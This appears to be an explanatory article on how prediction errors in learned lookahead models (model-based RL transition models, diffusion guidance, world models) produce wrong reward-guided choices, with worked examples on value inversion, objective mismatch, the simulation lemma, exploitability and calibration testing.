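# How errors in learned lookahead models corrupt reward-guided decisions

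## What a lookahead model is and how it steers decisions

A lookahead model is a learned model that predicts what may follow from a state, an action or a half-finished sample. AI systems use these models to compare options before choosing one. For example, a robot controller predicts where each of several pushes would slide a cup, then makes the push that is predicted to bring it nearest the shelf. An image generator predicts which finished pictures could emerge from a half-formed one and steers towards those that a scoring function rates highly. These systems depend heavily on their predictions because they never observe what the rejected options would have led to.

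To make each decision, a procedure called the planner proposes options, and the lookahead model predicts what could follow from each. A reward function then gives each predicted outcome a numerical score, and the planner picks the option with the best score.

A driver's train leaves in 60 minutes, and a navigation program compares two routes to the station. The motorway takes 35 minutes on 80% of days and 80 minutes on the other 20%, when it jams. The back roads always take 50 minutes. The program awards 100 points for catching the train and subtracts one point for each minute of driving, so a clear motorway earns 65 points and a jammed one −80. An option's *value* is its average score weighted by probability, so the motorway's value is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × (−80) = 36 points. The back roads have a value of 50, so the program recommends them. *Regret* is the value of the best available option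 minus the value of the chosen option, so a program that picked the motorway would incur a regret of 14 points.

### Planning with a learned transition model

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from rewards. At each step it finds itself in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and lands in a new state. Value here covers a whole stream of rewards. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard definition for a state s and an action a:

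Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

E is the expectation, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The definition also assumes a policy, a rule that picks the later actions.

A method is model-based if it learns a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The usual way to plan with one is model predictive control. The planner draws many candidate action sequences. For each sequence, it feeds the current state and the first action into the model, then feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and so on until it has an imagined trajectory. The number of steps it predicts is the *horizon*. The planner adds up the predicted rewards along each trajectory and selects the sequence with the highest total. It then executes only the first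 action of that sequence, observes the actual next state, and plans again.

Planners differ in how they draw the candidates. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, starts with random shooting, which tries random sequences and keeps the best. The cross-entropy method samples sequences from a bell curve, refits the curve to the highest-scoring sequences and repeats. *ORD-WM* (2026) uses this method for robot manipulation, with the gap between predicted and desired object positions as the cost. *SkyJEPA* (2026) steers a four-rotor drone with a related method that weights the sampled sequences by how well they score.

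Rewards beyond the horizon need separate treatment. TD-MPC2, a widely used planning algorithm, adds a learned estimate of value at the last imagined state. As Chang and colleagues write it, with H for the horizon and z for the predicted states, a trajectory scores

R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(z_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H),

where a_H is the action that the policy would take at the end. Horizons of about three steps are common, so the final term can carry most of the score.

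Constant replanning gives the method some tolerance for bad forecasts. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) credits it with correcting for both model errors and outside disturbances. But replanning cannot undo an action the agent has already executed, and some planners replan less often. The controller in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) executes the first several actions of the chosen sequence before replanning.

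The model learned from recorded experience, but the planner may propose actions that rarely appear in that data. *Support* describes how well the training data cover the states and actions that the planner evaluates. Where support is thin, the model extrapolates, and a planner that searches extensively may pick an option because the model's error makes it look better than it is. This failure is called model exploitation.

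### Steering a diffusion or flow model

Diffusion and flow models generate images, video, molecules and proteins. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes both as ways of moving probability from a simple distribution, usually Gaussian noise, to the distribution of the data. Flow models move each sample along a deterministic path, while diffusion models traditionally add new randomness along the way. The same trained network can often be used for either kind of sampling.

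Training runs in the opposite direction from generation. Take a clean image z and mix it with noise ε:

x_t = α_t z + σ_t ε

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean image. A network is trained on many such mixtures to estimate, for each, the average of the clean images that could have produced it. To generate an image, the system starts from pure noise and takes many small steps towards t = 1, using the network's estimate to set the direction of each step. A *half-finished sample* is the state x_t partway through, when only some features of the image are settled.

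A reward function cannot directly score a half-finished sample. As *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out, rewards typically apply to clean images, but the sampler must choose its direction while the image is still noisy. For example, a blur that could still become either a dog or a cat has no score of its own under a reward for cats, so it must be judged by what it may become. The *endpoint distribution*, which papers call the posterior, gives the probability of each finished sample that a half-finished one could become. The generative model defines this distribution, so it is its own lookahead model.

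Steering also has to keep the results realistic. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, give the example of protein design, where the reward might be how tightly a protein binds its target. A search for the highest binding score alone could leave the range of plausible proteins. The usual goal is instead a tilted distribution, proportional to

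p(x) · exp(r(x)),

in which p(x) is the model's original probability for the finished sample x and r(x) its reward. Among all distributions, this one strikes the best balance between high average reward and a penalty for departing from the original model.

The tilt fixes how a half-finished sample must be scored. Each finished sample carries a weight of exp(r). If one adds noise to the reweighted samples, a half-finished sample x becomes more or less common in proportion to the average weight of its possible endpoints, E[exp r(X₁) | X_t = x], where X₁ is the finished sample. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, derives this in a few lines, with time numbered the other way round. The logarithm of that average is the *soft value*:

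V_t(x) = log E[exp r(X₁) | X_t = x]

Uehara and colleagues describe the soft value function, V_t, as a look-ahead function from an unfinished state to the final reward. A guided sampler can add a correction to each step in the direction that increases V_t fastest, or it can run a population of samples side by side and favour those with a high soft value. Both methods repeat a version of the propose, predict, score and choose loop throughout generation.

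Ordinary value is the average reward. Soft value is the log of the average exponentiated reward, so a rare high reward can raise it much more. Suppose every endpoint of sample A has a reward of 2, while sample B has a 1% chance of reaching a reward of 10 and otherwise gets 0. A has the higher ordinary value, at 2 compared with 0.1. The soft value of A is also 2, but that of B is log(0.99 + 0.01 × e¹⁰), or about 5.4, because the exponential gives the reward of 10 a weight of about 22,000.

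Ordinary value is the average reward from B if the sampler is not steered any further, whereas soft value takes into account that later steps can still be steered. A sampler that forces B all the way to the good endpoint gets a reward of 10, minus a penalty of log 100 (about 4.6) for making a 1% outcome certain, which leaves about 5.4. Soft value is never lower than ordinary value, and the two are equal only if all endpoints have the same reward. They also get closer as the reward is given less weight. Lu multiplies r by a strength β and shows that the two steering rules agree to first order as β becomes small.

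Computing the exact soft value requires averaging over every possible endpoint. *How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this computation intractable in high dimensions, even though a deterministic sampler follows only one path. *Diamond Maps* (Holderrieth, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also says the estimate must account for all possible futures. Practical systems approximate the soft value, and some do so with a flow map, a network that jumps from a half-finished sample to an endpoint in one step.

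### World models that predict latent states or video

A world model is a lookahead model of an environment. Reinforcement learning researchers often use the term narrowly, for a transition model plus a reward predictor, while others mean a general simulator that can answer what-if questions (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, *World Models*, 2026). Both are built on predicting the next state, and often the next observation and reward, from the current state and action.

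Designers have to choose what the model predicts. Some world models generate images or video frames, so a person can watch the forecast and notice errors such as a cup passing through a table. But video is slow to generate, and *Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model with limited capacity may use it on the background, which fills most of the frame, rather than on the small moving object that matters for the task. Other world models, such as TD-MPC2 and the JEPA models, compress each observation into a latent state, a list of numbers, and predict only the next list. These forecasts take less computation and can leave out details that don't matter for control, but nobody can check them by eye.

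This setting overlaps with the previous one. DreamerV4, which learns to play Minecraft, uses a diffusion model as its world model. The network generates the next latent video frame from recent frames and the player's action, so an endpoint is a possible next moment of the game.

*ORD-WM* lists two uses of world models besides planning at decision time: training a policy on imagined trajectories, and evaluating a policy without running it in reality. In both cases, the loop runs before deployment. A policy trained inside a faulty model retains the errors it learned there, and there may be no forecast to inspect when it acts.

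### Three places where an error can sit

A bad choice can come from an error in the forecast, in the reward function, or in the procedure that turns forecasts into a value, and the three can look identical from outside. Each fault below makes the driver in the earlier example choose the motorway, whose true value is 36 points, over the back roads, whose true value is 50.

| What the program gets wrong | Motorway score | Back-road score | Choice |
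|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36 | 50 | Back roads |
| Forecast: jams on 5% of days | 57.75 | 50 | Motorway |
| Forecast: no jams at all | 65 | 50 | Motorway |
| Reward: counts only the minutes | −44 | −50 | Motorway |
| Procedure: scores the average trip | 56 | 50 | Motorway |

The first faulty forecast has poor *calibration*, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occur. If a program is well calibrated, a jam occurs on one in five of the days when it predicts a 20% chance of one. The second forecast is a case of *mode dropping*, in which a model fails to produce a whole group of outcomes that really occur. Lu explains that this matters for a generative model in particular because it is a sampler. If the data form two separate clusters of equal weight, a sampler has to visit both equally often, whereas an optimiser may correctly return a point from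 only one.

With a faulty reward, the program can predict every journey perfectly and still send the driver the wrong way, because the reward has no term for the train. Engineers can often examine the reward on its own. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) uses the same separation to plan for new tasks, keeping the learned dynamics and replacing the reward function.

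Faults in the procedure are easier to overlook. In the last row, the program has the right probabilities and the right reward, but it averages the journey times to 44 minutes before applying the reward. It therefore scores a single trip that catches the train comfortably but never takes place. Many guidance methods for diffusion models do something similar. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) explains that these methods replace the soft value with the expected reward, and then replace the expected reward with the reward of the average endpoint. For the blur that could become a dog or a cat, that means scoring a mixture of the two. Other methods average exp(r) over a few sampled endpoints, but *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) points out that a small sample introduces its own bias.

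A planner in reinforcement learning can choose badly even when its model and rewards are exact, if it ignores what the agent will observe between moves. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a small example in which an agent goes up or down, twice. If it goes down first, its total reward is 20 whatever it does next. If it goes up first, it reaches one of two equally likely states. To earn 30, its second move must be up in one state and down in the other, and the wrong move earns nothing. A planner that fixes both moves in advance values going up first at 15, so it goes down. An agent that sees which state it has reached before choosing its second move can earn 30 every time, 10 more than the planner gets.

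## How a prediction error becomes a wrong choice

Suppose a planner must choose between two options. Option A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9 and −100 with probability 0.1, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Option B always gives a reward of 2, so it is the better choice. If the lookahead model leaves out the rare loss, it predicts that A always gives 10, and the planner chooses A. The regret is 2 − (−1) = 3.

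The model can cause this mistake even if it still predicts some chance of the loss. If it gives the loss a probability q, it values A at 10 − 110q, which exceeds B's value of 2 whenever q is below 8/110, or about 7.3%. The planner therefore wrongly picks A if the forecast is 7%, but correctly picks B if it is 8%. The regret is 3 whether q is 7% or zero. Overestimating the probability does no harm here. A model that puts it at 40% undervalues A by 33 points, but the planner still picks B.

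A model that overvalues both options by 50 points scores A at 49 and B at 52. The planner correctly picks B, even though these errors are much larger than the 11-point error of the model that dropped the loss. The planner only compares scores, so an error matters only if it changes the difference between them. B is truly better by 3 points, so the planner wrongly picks A once the model overvalues A by over 3 points more than it overvalues B. The two options then form a *value inversion*, a pair that the model ranks in the opposite order from their true values.

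### Errors that all options share

Robot planners often score an action sequence by how close its predicted outcome comes to a goal. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the error in these predictions is common to all the action sequences being compared. They ran 300 different sequences from the same simulator state and compared the actual endpoints with the predicted ones. The mean squared error is exactly the sum of the error in the average predicted endpoint, which all the sequences share, and the error in how each sequence's endpoint departs from that average.

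The part of the prediction error shared across candidates was larger than the candidate-specific part in 14 of 16 pairings of model and task. Min and colleagues then corrected one part at a time by substituting the real outcomes. In six of those 14 pairings, correcting the candidate-specific part improved the ranking more than correcting the shared part, although it left more prediction error.

An error shared by all the predicted outcomes can still change their ranking. Suppose a cup should end up at a mark on a table. One push would leave it 1 cm to the right of the mark, and another would leave it 2 cm to the left. If the model places both outcomes 2 cm too far to the right, it predicts distances of 3 cm and 0 cm, and the planner picks the worse push. An error of 0.4 cm would have left the ranking intact. Shifting every prediction has the same effect as moving the goal, which matters once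 the shift is comparable to the distances involved. In a separate test on a world model called LeWorldModel, Min and colleagues found that correcting the shared part of the error helped more on two tasks. They did not determine why the two tests disagree.

In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) isolate the part of the error that can change a choice. They shift all the model's predicted costs by the same amount and multiply them by the same positive number to fit the true costs as closely as possible. Neither operation changes the order of the predicted costs. The largest remaining error is the *decision-relevant residual*, and the true cost of the planner's pick can exceed that of the best candidate by at most twice this residual. In the A/B example, subtracting 50 leaves no residual for the model that overvalued both options. For the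 model that dropped the loss, even the best fit leaves an error of 1.5 on each option, so the bound is 3, which equals the regret.

To test the idea, Lu and colleagues saved 128 action sequences from the planner at each starting state and executed all of them in a simulator. Every model then chose from the same sequences. Further training reduced the prediction error in all 18 combinations of model, task and training recipe, but significantly improved the choices in only seven.

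Error fell by the same 23% in two of the combinations. On PushT, a block-pushing task, the trained model closed 57% of the gap between the original model's choices and those based on the true outcomes. On a cube-moving task, it closed 8%, which was within the noise. Training changed 80% of the picks on the cube task, but 13% got better, 16% got worse and the rest were ties. The decision-relevant residual fell by 19% on PushT and by only 3% on the cube task.

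### Objective mismatch

Developers usually train a transition model to maximize likelihood, the probability it assigns to what actually happened, but then judge it by how well it helps an agent act. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

The A/B example shows how the two aims can conflict. The true probability of the loss is 10%. Over many trials, a model that predicts 7% has a higher average log-likelihood (−0.331) than one that predicts 20% (−0.362). Selecting by likelihood would therefore keep the first model, even though it leads to the wrong option and the second leads to the right one.

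Lambert and colleagues deliberately built a model that predicted accurately but controlled badly, using a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They started with a model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. This proves that such models can exist, but because the search was adversarial, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces them.

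In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued ordinary training of LeWorldModel on PushT for five more epochs, or passes through the data. During the first epoch, the error in predicting the next state fell by 32% and planning success rose from 90.0% to 94.4%. After that, the error kept falling but success did not keep rising, and the correlation between the two was −0.010 across the 15 checkpoints from the end of the first epoch onwards. On TwoRoom, a navigation task, a 93% cut in error brought no detectable gain in planning, though the test could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points and may have missed a small benefit.

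One reason for the mismatch is that total error includes errors in details that don't affect the task. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state, and six of them, such as the position of a wandering distractor, are irrelevant to the task. They added noise to the predictions, either on the irrelevant numbers alone or mainly on the relevant ones. Two models whose total errors differed by 1% succeeded in 97% and 37% of episodes.

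Which prediction errors matter depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' first task, noise on a colour bit did no harm. In their second, the colour determined which of two goals was safe and which was a hazard, and the same noise cut success from 97% to 82%.

Another model in this study failed in much the same way as the model that drops the rare loss. Wang and colleagues trained it on random actions, which seldom pick up the key, so it never learned that the agent has the key after picking it up. Its average errors were small, but at the moment of pickup it predicted 0.19 for the number that records whether the agent has the key, and the door opens only when that number is above 0.5. Every imagined route to the goal therefore ended at a closed door, and the agent never succeeded.

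Wang and colleagues proposed measuring error only on the relevant numbers. This error predicted success almost perfectly for the models with artificial noise, but it did not correctly rank seven trained models. The model with the lowest relevant error had been trained without the irrelevant numbers, and it succeeded in only 4% of episodes because its imagined trajectories drifted away from its training data.

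The mismatch can also affect how researchers compare video models. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that scoring them mainly by visual quality repeats the same mistake.

### Value equivalence

If predictions matter only through the values they produce, a model could aim to get just those values right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a definition. Take a policy π and a function v that assigns a value to every state. The Bellman update is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

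T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

Here A is the action that the policy takes in state s, and S′ is the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and functions if they produce the same update for every policy and function in the set.

A value-equivalent model can predict outcomes that never happen. In the A/B example, it might predict that A always gives a reward of −1. A never gives that reward, but its average reward is −1, so the planner correctly picks B. If insurance capped the loss at 20, A would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, but the model would still predict a reward of −1 and the planner would still pick B, which would now be the worse option. The model also gives A a soft value of −1 instead of about 9.9, because soft value depends on the whole distribution of rewards.

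Adding policies and functions to the set reduces the number of equivalent models until only the true one remains. With 10 states and 2 actions, a transition model has 180 free parameters. Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave at most 10 × (20 − mk) of these parameters undetermined. With two policies, five functions leave at most 100 undetermined, and ten functions leave none.

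The value-equivalence principle is most useful when a network is too small to represent the whole environment. Grimm and colleagues prove that maximum-likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models trained on the principle can outperform conventional ones of the same capacity. But the designer has to know in advance which policies and values will matter.

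### The simulation lemma

Training a model to predict accurately has a theoretical justification. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to the simulation lemma, which guarantees that a sufficiently accurate transition model gives approximately correct values.

Suppose that the model has the correct rewards, all between 0 and 1. For each state and action, compare the model's probabilities for the next state with the real ones, and measure how much of the probability is in the wrong place. Let δ be the largest such share for any state and action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original bound on the difference between a policy's true value V and its predicted value V̂, which in this case is

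|V − V̂| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

Such a bound can be derived by running reality and the model side by side from the same state under the same policy, with their random draws matched so that they land in the same state as often as possible. If δ is 1%, two runs that are in the same state have a probability of at least 0.99 of landing in the same state at the next step. They therefore agree for all t steps with probability at least 0.99ᵗ, and diverge at some point with probability at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ. The last column of the table gives the resulting limit on the error in total undiscounted reward.

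| Steps | Probability of having parted, at most | Error in total reward, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4 out of 10 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 10.5 out of 50 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 36.6 out of 100 |

The original proof in effect adds another 1% at every step, so after 200 steps it counts 200% of the probability as wrong. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much probability the two still share. They then assume the worst about the rest, namely that one path earns the maximum reward at every later step and the other earns nothing:

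|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. If δ is 1%, the original bound allows an error of 99 and the new one allows 49.7. If δ is 2%, the original bound is 198, which is above the largest possible value and so rules nothing out, while the new one is 66.4.

Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches this bound, so no general bound can be tighter. In their case, the agent actually stays in a rewarding state forever, but the model assigns a probability δ at each step to moving into a state with no reward and no exit.

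If no policy's estimated value is off by more than some amount, the regret is at most twice that amount, because the model can both overvalue the policy the planner picks and undervalue the best one. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) extends this bound to planners that consider only some policies. The regret is then at most the loss from leaving out better policies, plus twice the largest value error among the policies that remain. Considering more policies can reduce the first term, but it can also increase the second, because the added policies may have larger value errors.

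The lemma's guarantee is weaker in practice than it seems, because δ is the worst error over all states and actions, including those the training data never covered. Wei and colleagues give a version based on the model's average error on recorded behaviour, but it needs a second term for how far the new policy departs from that behaviour. More accurate training does not shrink this term, and planning usually aims to improve on the recorded behaviour, which requires departing from it.

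### Why inversions are almost unavoidable

A small value error can still reverse the order of two options. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, therefore define a safe model by whether it keeps policies in the right order. Let J_T(π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π under the transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

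J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is reality and T′ is the learned model, this is a value inversion between two policies. Whether such an inversion exists depends on the reward function and the policies available to the planner.

Their main theorem applies to policy sets that contain an open set, meaning at least one policy together with every sufficiently small adjustment to its action probabilities. On such a set, an inversion must exist unless the two models order all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A model that treats some unequal policies as equal, but not all policies as equal, must therefore also reverse the order of at least one pair.

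The proof considers small changes to a policy's action probabilities. Under each model, some direction of change increases value fastest. If the two models' directions differ, some adjustment raises value under one model and lowers it under the other. Taking a small step from the policy along that adjustment, and another in the opposite direction, gives an inverted pair, two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the directions agree everywhere in the open set, value rises and falls together under both models there. Because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, this agreement extends to all policies, so the two models must order them identically.

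The theorem covers the set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. It also covers two subsets that might have seemed safer: almost deterministic policies and those whose value is within a fixed margin of the best.

It does not apply to a planner that compares a finite list of candidates, but such a planner can still choose wrongly, even from a short list. In the A/B example, the model that leaves out the loss ranks the two options in the wrong order.

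*Reward hacking* is the equivalent failure for a reward function, where a substitute reward favours a policy that is worse under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that this failure can be avoided for almost any finite set of policies, because some substitute reward orders the policies differently from the true reward without reversing any pair. It might, for example, score two unequal policies as equal.

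Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the same guarantee does not hold for transition models. In their counterexample, an agent has two states, two actions and three policies. One policy earns a reward in both states, another in only one, and the third in neither. The policies rank in that order under every possible transition model. The failure of the guarantee is therefore harmless in this case, because no error in the model could lead a planner to choose the wrong policy from the three. The researchers leave open whether some other condition would ensure safety on finite sets.

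They also prove that any case of model exploitation can be turned into one of reward hacking. Given an inverted pair of policies, they construct a reward that scores each state and action by how much more often the truly worse policy visits it than the better one does. Under this reward, the worse policy scores higher in the real environment, just as it did in the faulty model.

A substitute reward can change the ranking of policies in cases where an error in the predicted states cannot. Suppose an agent must choose one of two buttons and press it forever. The true reward is given for pressing the left button and the substitute reward for pressing the right one, so the substitute reverses the ranking of the two policies. An error in the predicted states could not reverse it, because the states have no effect on the reward.

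### The safe horizon

Some inversions are too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define *ε-exploitation*, which requires the two policies to differ by more than ε under both models, in opposite directions. For this to happen, the two models must disagree by more than ε about the value of at least one of the policies. The simulation lemma limits that disagreement, and the limit is tighter for shorter horizons. The researchers use it to derive a *safe horizon*:

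H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Inversions larger than ε cannot occur if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than H. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps here. By this rule, planning ten times as far requires a model that is a hundred times as accurate. The drawback of a short horizon is that it gives little weight to later rewards.

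The formula is hard to apply to a real system because it requires the worst error over all states and actions, which cannot be measured from recorded data that leave some actions out. The theorem also covers only finite sets of states, and its measure of error would be too strict for continuous ones. Suppose a model predicts a single position for a cup, and the cup lands one millimetre away. The model gave the real outcome a probability of zero, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, even if the error is harmless.

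### How often inversions occur and what they cost

The exploitability theorem guarantees at least one inverted pair. It does not establish what share of pairs the model inverts, how large the reversals are, or whether a planner would ever have to choose between the two policies. A model could rank two terrible policies in the wrong order and still rank the best one first. The theorem also holds for policies within any margin of the best, however small, so some of the inversions it guarantees would lose almost no reward.

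Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculated actual inversions in a three-state environment where no policy could be worth more than 10. They compared policies that differed in a single action probability. The largest inversion was only 0.66 for a model with δ = 0.81, but 4.35 for a more accurate model with δ = 0.64. The theoretical limits were about 8.8 and 8.5, respectively. A third model, with δ = 0.14, ranked all the policies correctly. The researchers searched random models to find the two with inversions, so these examples cannot show how common inversions are.

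Lu and colleagues counted the states in which a planner using the model's predictions made a clearly worse pick, even though the true outcomes would have led it to a nearly optimal one. Before further training, this happened in 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task. The candidates came from the last round of the planner's search, where many are almost equally good, so a wrong pick often does little harm. On PushT, LeWorldModel led to a clearly worse pick in 61% of test states, but the planner still reached the goal in 88% of test scenes when it could observe the results and replan.

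## Checking whether the predicted probabilities are right

In the A/B example, the planner chose wrongly when the model predicted a 7% chance of the large loss instead of 10%. A single outcome can't reveal this error, because the loss is possible but unlikely under either forecast. A tester has to collect many forecasts and compare the predicted probabilities with how often the outcomes occurred.

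*Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) uses quantiles to define calibration for continuous outcomes, such as a position. The predicted 90% quantile is the value that the outcome should fall below with 90% probability. If the model is calibrated, outcomes fall below this value 90% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.

### The test, step by step

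The first step is to set aside recorded transitions that played no part in training. A tester who also plans to correct the probabilities needs one set of held-out data for the correction and another for the final test. The data is best split by whole episodes, because neighbouring time steps are nearly identical. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a world model of a four-legged robot on 10,000 recorded time steps but counted them as only 20 independent trajectories.

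Next, give the model each held-out state and action, and record which predicted quantiles the real outcome fell below. Suppose a model forecasts a drone's height one second ahead, and a test on many flights gives these results:

| Predicted quantile | Outcomes that should fall below it | Outcomes that did |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22% |
| 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 90% | 90% | 79% |

A plot of the last column against the second is called a *reliability curve*, and for a calibrated model it is a straight diagonal. This model's forecasts are centred correctly but too narrow. The range between its 10% and 90% quantiles should contain 80% of outcomes, but the percentage it does contain, called the *interval coverage*, is 79 − 22 = 57%. Malik and colleagues summarise the curve by adding the squared gaps between the two columns, which here gives 0.12² + 0.01² + 0.11² = 0.027.

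The test also needs a *proper score*, a penalty whose average is lowest when the predicted distribution is the true one. An example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A proper score combines calibration with *sharpness*, which is how close the predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1. Without a proper score, a model could pass by always predicting how often the event happens in the long run.

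All of these checks also need to cover each prediction distance the planner uses and the actions it would choose. A model can pass one step ahead on logged actions but fail both at longer distances and on the planner's actions.

Many video models output samples but not probabilities, so the tester has to generate many videos from the same starting image and count the outcomes. *CaliBench* (2026) does this for scenes with known odds, such as a Galton board, where balls bounce through rows of pins into bins. In 1,728 generated videos, the models concentrated too much probability on a few outcomes, even when individual videos looked realistic. No model was consistently close to the true odds.

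Some easier checks can miss this kind of error. *Beyond Visual Fidelity* (2026) tests models of a Pac-Man game in which ghosts move at random, and finds that valid transitions do not imply calibrated probabilities. A model could move a ghost only to permitted squares and still choose among them with the wrong frequencies. *How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) treats a rank correlation between uncertainty and accuracy as evidence of calibration, but multiplying every uncertainty by ten would leave that correlation unchanged.

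### When a wrong spread changes the choice

Whether a miscalibrated spread matters depends on how the system turns outcomes into a score. Suppose one option's reward follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ = 0 and standard deviation σ = 1, while the other option always gives a reward of 1. The model gets the mean right but predicts a standard deviation of 2.

The expected reward of the first option is 0 under either standard deviation, so a planner that compares expected rewards correctly picks the certain option. The soft value, however, is

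log E[exp(r)] = μ + σ²/2

Multiplying a Gaussian density by exp(r) gives another Gaussian density, shifted up by σ² and scaled by exp(μ + σ²/2). The model's error therefore raises the soft value from 0.5 to 2 and reverses the choice.

Expected reward also depends on the spread if the reward has a threshold. Suppose the first option now gives a reward of 10 if its outcome exceeds 2 and nothing otherwise. The true probability of exceeding 2 is 2.3%, but the model's estimate is 15.9%.

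| Score | First option, true σ = 1 | First option, predicted σ = 2 | Certain option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft value | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Expected reward with threshold | 0.23 | 1.59 | 1 |

Stronger guidance makes the problem worse. Multiplying the reward by β multiplies the mean's contribution to the soft value by β and the spread's contribution by β². At β = 10, the same error in σ adds 150 to the first option's score, while the certain option scores only 10.

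### Chance in the world and ignorance in the model

A forecast can be wide for two reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the world, such as random gusts that push a drone off course. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from having too little data, and is the only one of the two that more data can remove.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, represent the two separately in a planning algorithm called PETS. For chance, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single prediction. For one predicted number and a real outcome y, the training loss is

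(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

A larger variance reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. The average loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error, so the network learns to predict a wide range where outcomes vary a lot.

To measure ignorance, PETS trains an *ensemble* of five such networks, each on its own random resample of the data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. Suppose two networks predict that a cup will slide 10 cm and 14 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The average of their variances, 1 cm², represents chance, and the variance of their means, 4 cm², represents ignorance. The total variance is 5 cm², so the standard deviation is about 2.2 cm.

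Chua and colleagues compared the designs on four simulated control tasks. Ensembles of probabilistic networks earned the highest rewards on all of them except the simplest, swinging up a pole on a cart. Overall, single probabilistic networks came second, ensembles of deterministic networks third and single deterministic networks last. The results support representing both kinds of uncertainty, but they don't establish that the predicted probabilities were right, because the experiment measured rewards.

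An ensemble can lower prediction error without improving decisions. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compares models for steering a simulated robot around obstacles. An ensemble of three networks had a lower prediction error than a single network (0.90 compared with 1.47), but the robot collided more often with the ensemble (in 38% of episodes compared with 14%).

The variance a network predicts is unreliable far from its training data, because the loss does not constrain it there. Chua and colleagues found that it sometimes collapsed to zero or grew enormously. They limited it to the range the network had produced on the training data, which prevents extreme values but does not make the variance correct.

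A third source of error is *model inadequacy*, which occurs when the network is too simple to represent the true function. In *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 5,000 points from the curve x + sin(4x) + sin(13x). The smaller networks could not fit it. Members of an ensemble can agree on the same wrong curve, and their disagreement did not reliably show where the errors were. The learned variance did, because the loss rewards a larger σ² wherever errors are large, whatever their cause.

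### Training losses that shrink the spread

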